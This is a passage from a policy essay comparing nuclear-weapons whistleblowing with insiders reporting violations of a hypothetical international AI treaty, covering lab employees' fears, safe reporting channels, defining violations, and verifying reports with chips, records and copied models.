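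These sources took a smaller risk than a treaty informant would. They described their fears anonymously to an American news outlet, and the likely penalty was losing a job. Even the risk of losing a job deters people. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and all four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. A treaty informant would make the same disclosure to an international body with Chinese members instead of a reporter, and could go to prison for it if a government had taken over the work and classified it.

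People who fear AI may still support a secret project to build it. One researcher who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone may report any attempt to build it, while another with the same fear may believe that China is cheating and that a careful American project would be safer. Companies reason in a similar way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A treaty would weaken this argument as long as people believed that the other side was complying.

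Some recent changes could make reporting feel less like betrayal. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic has argued for giving the world the option to slow or pause AI development. An employee who reported a violation of such a pause could point to the company's own stated position. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If evaluators were in the office every day, an employee could talk to one without attracting much attention. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the company can end it, and would have the most reason to do so if it had something to hide.

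Much less is known about researchers in China. Prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have signed international statements warning that AI could threaten humanity, so it is possible to express such fears publicly there. Telling foreigners about a state project is much more dangerous and could bring a life sentence. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had been told to hand over their passports. Nothing like Mills's interviews seems to have come out of a Chinese lab, perhaps because the staff are less worried or more afraid to talk.

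Melman's difficulty with the Soviet Union therefore arises again with China. The published lists suggest that the leading Chinese teams are no larger than the American ones, and their members would probably take a much greater risk by reporting. Interviews on equal terms in both countries would reduce this difference in risk, because Chinese researchers would not have to approach the inspectorate first. They would still have to trust that it could protect them and their families.

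### Nuclear weapons and AI on Portnoy's conditions

| Portnoy's condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | Many workers see the weapons as national defence | Many insiders fear the technology, but pay and national rivalry favour silence |
| A safe channel | Weapons plants are usually guarded and sometimes in closed cities | Most researchers work for civilian companies, though a government could move them to a guarded site |
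| Learning of a violation and recognizing it | Many people make parts without knowing their purpose, but a finished warhead is unmistakable | Researchers know what they are training, but may not know whether it is forbidden |
| Checking a report | Warheads and their materials are physical evidence | Inspectors can find undeclared chips, but staff can quickly delete or move code and models |

AI has the advantage on the second condition as long as the work stays in ordinary companies. An engineer in San Francisco can meet a lawyer after work, which the engineer in the closed Soviet city could not safely do. Moving the research to a military base would remove most of this advantage, though it would be hard to hide so many well-known people leaving at once.

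Whether workers can recognize a violation depends on how the treaty defines it. A limit on the number of chips in a training run is easy to understand, and an engineer who sees the run exceed it has something definite to report. A ban on research that makes AI more capable is much harder to apply, because the same improvement might make a medical program cheaper and a forbidden model stronger. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. Until negotiators settle that, a conscientious researcher could work on a forbidden project without being sure it was forbidden.

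Nuclear reports are easier to check than AI reports. The army technician's photographs of warhead serial numbers would lead inspectors to objects that are dangerous to move and hard to explain away. An AI researcher might give the right address, but inspectors might find only chips that the operator could plausibly claim were used for weather forecasting. Under some treaties, undeclared chips would themselves be a violation. If the chips were declared but used in a prohibited way, inspectors would need records. Scher notes that researchers tend to write down their ideas and experiments, so a search might find notes even after somebody had deleted the model.

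Portnoy saw early warning as a strength of citizen reporting, because people in a laboratory could reveal a weapon before a government had spent heavily on building it. Early warning matters even more with AI because a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied. A government can copy the model to another site before inspectors arrive, and nobody may be able to prove that every copy is gone.
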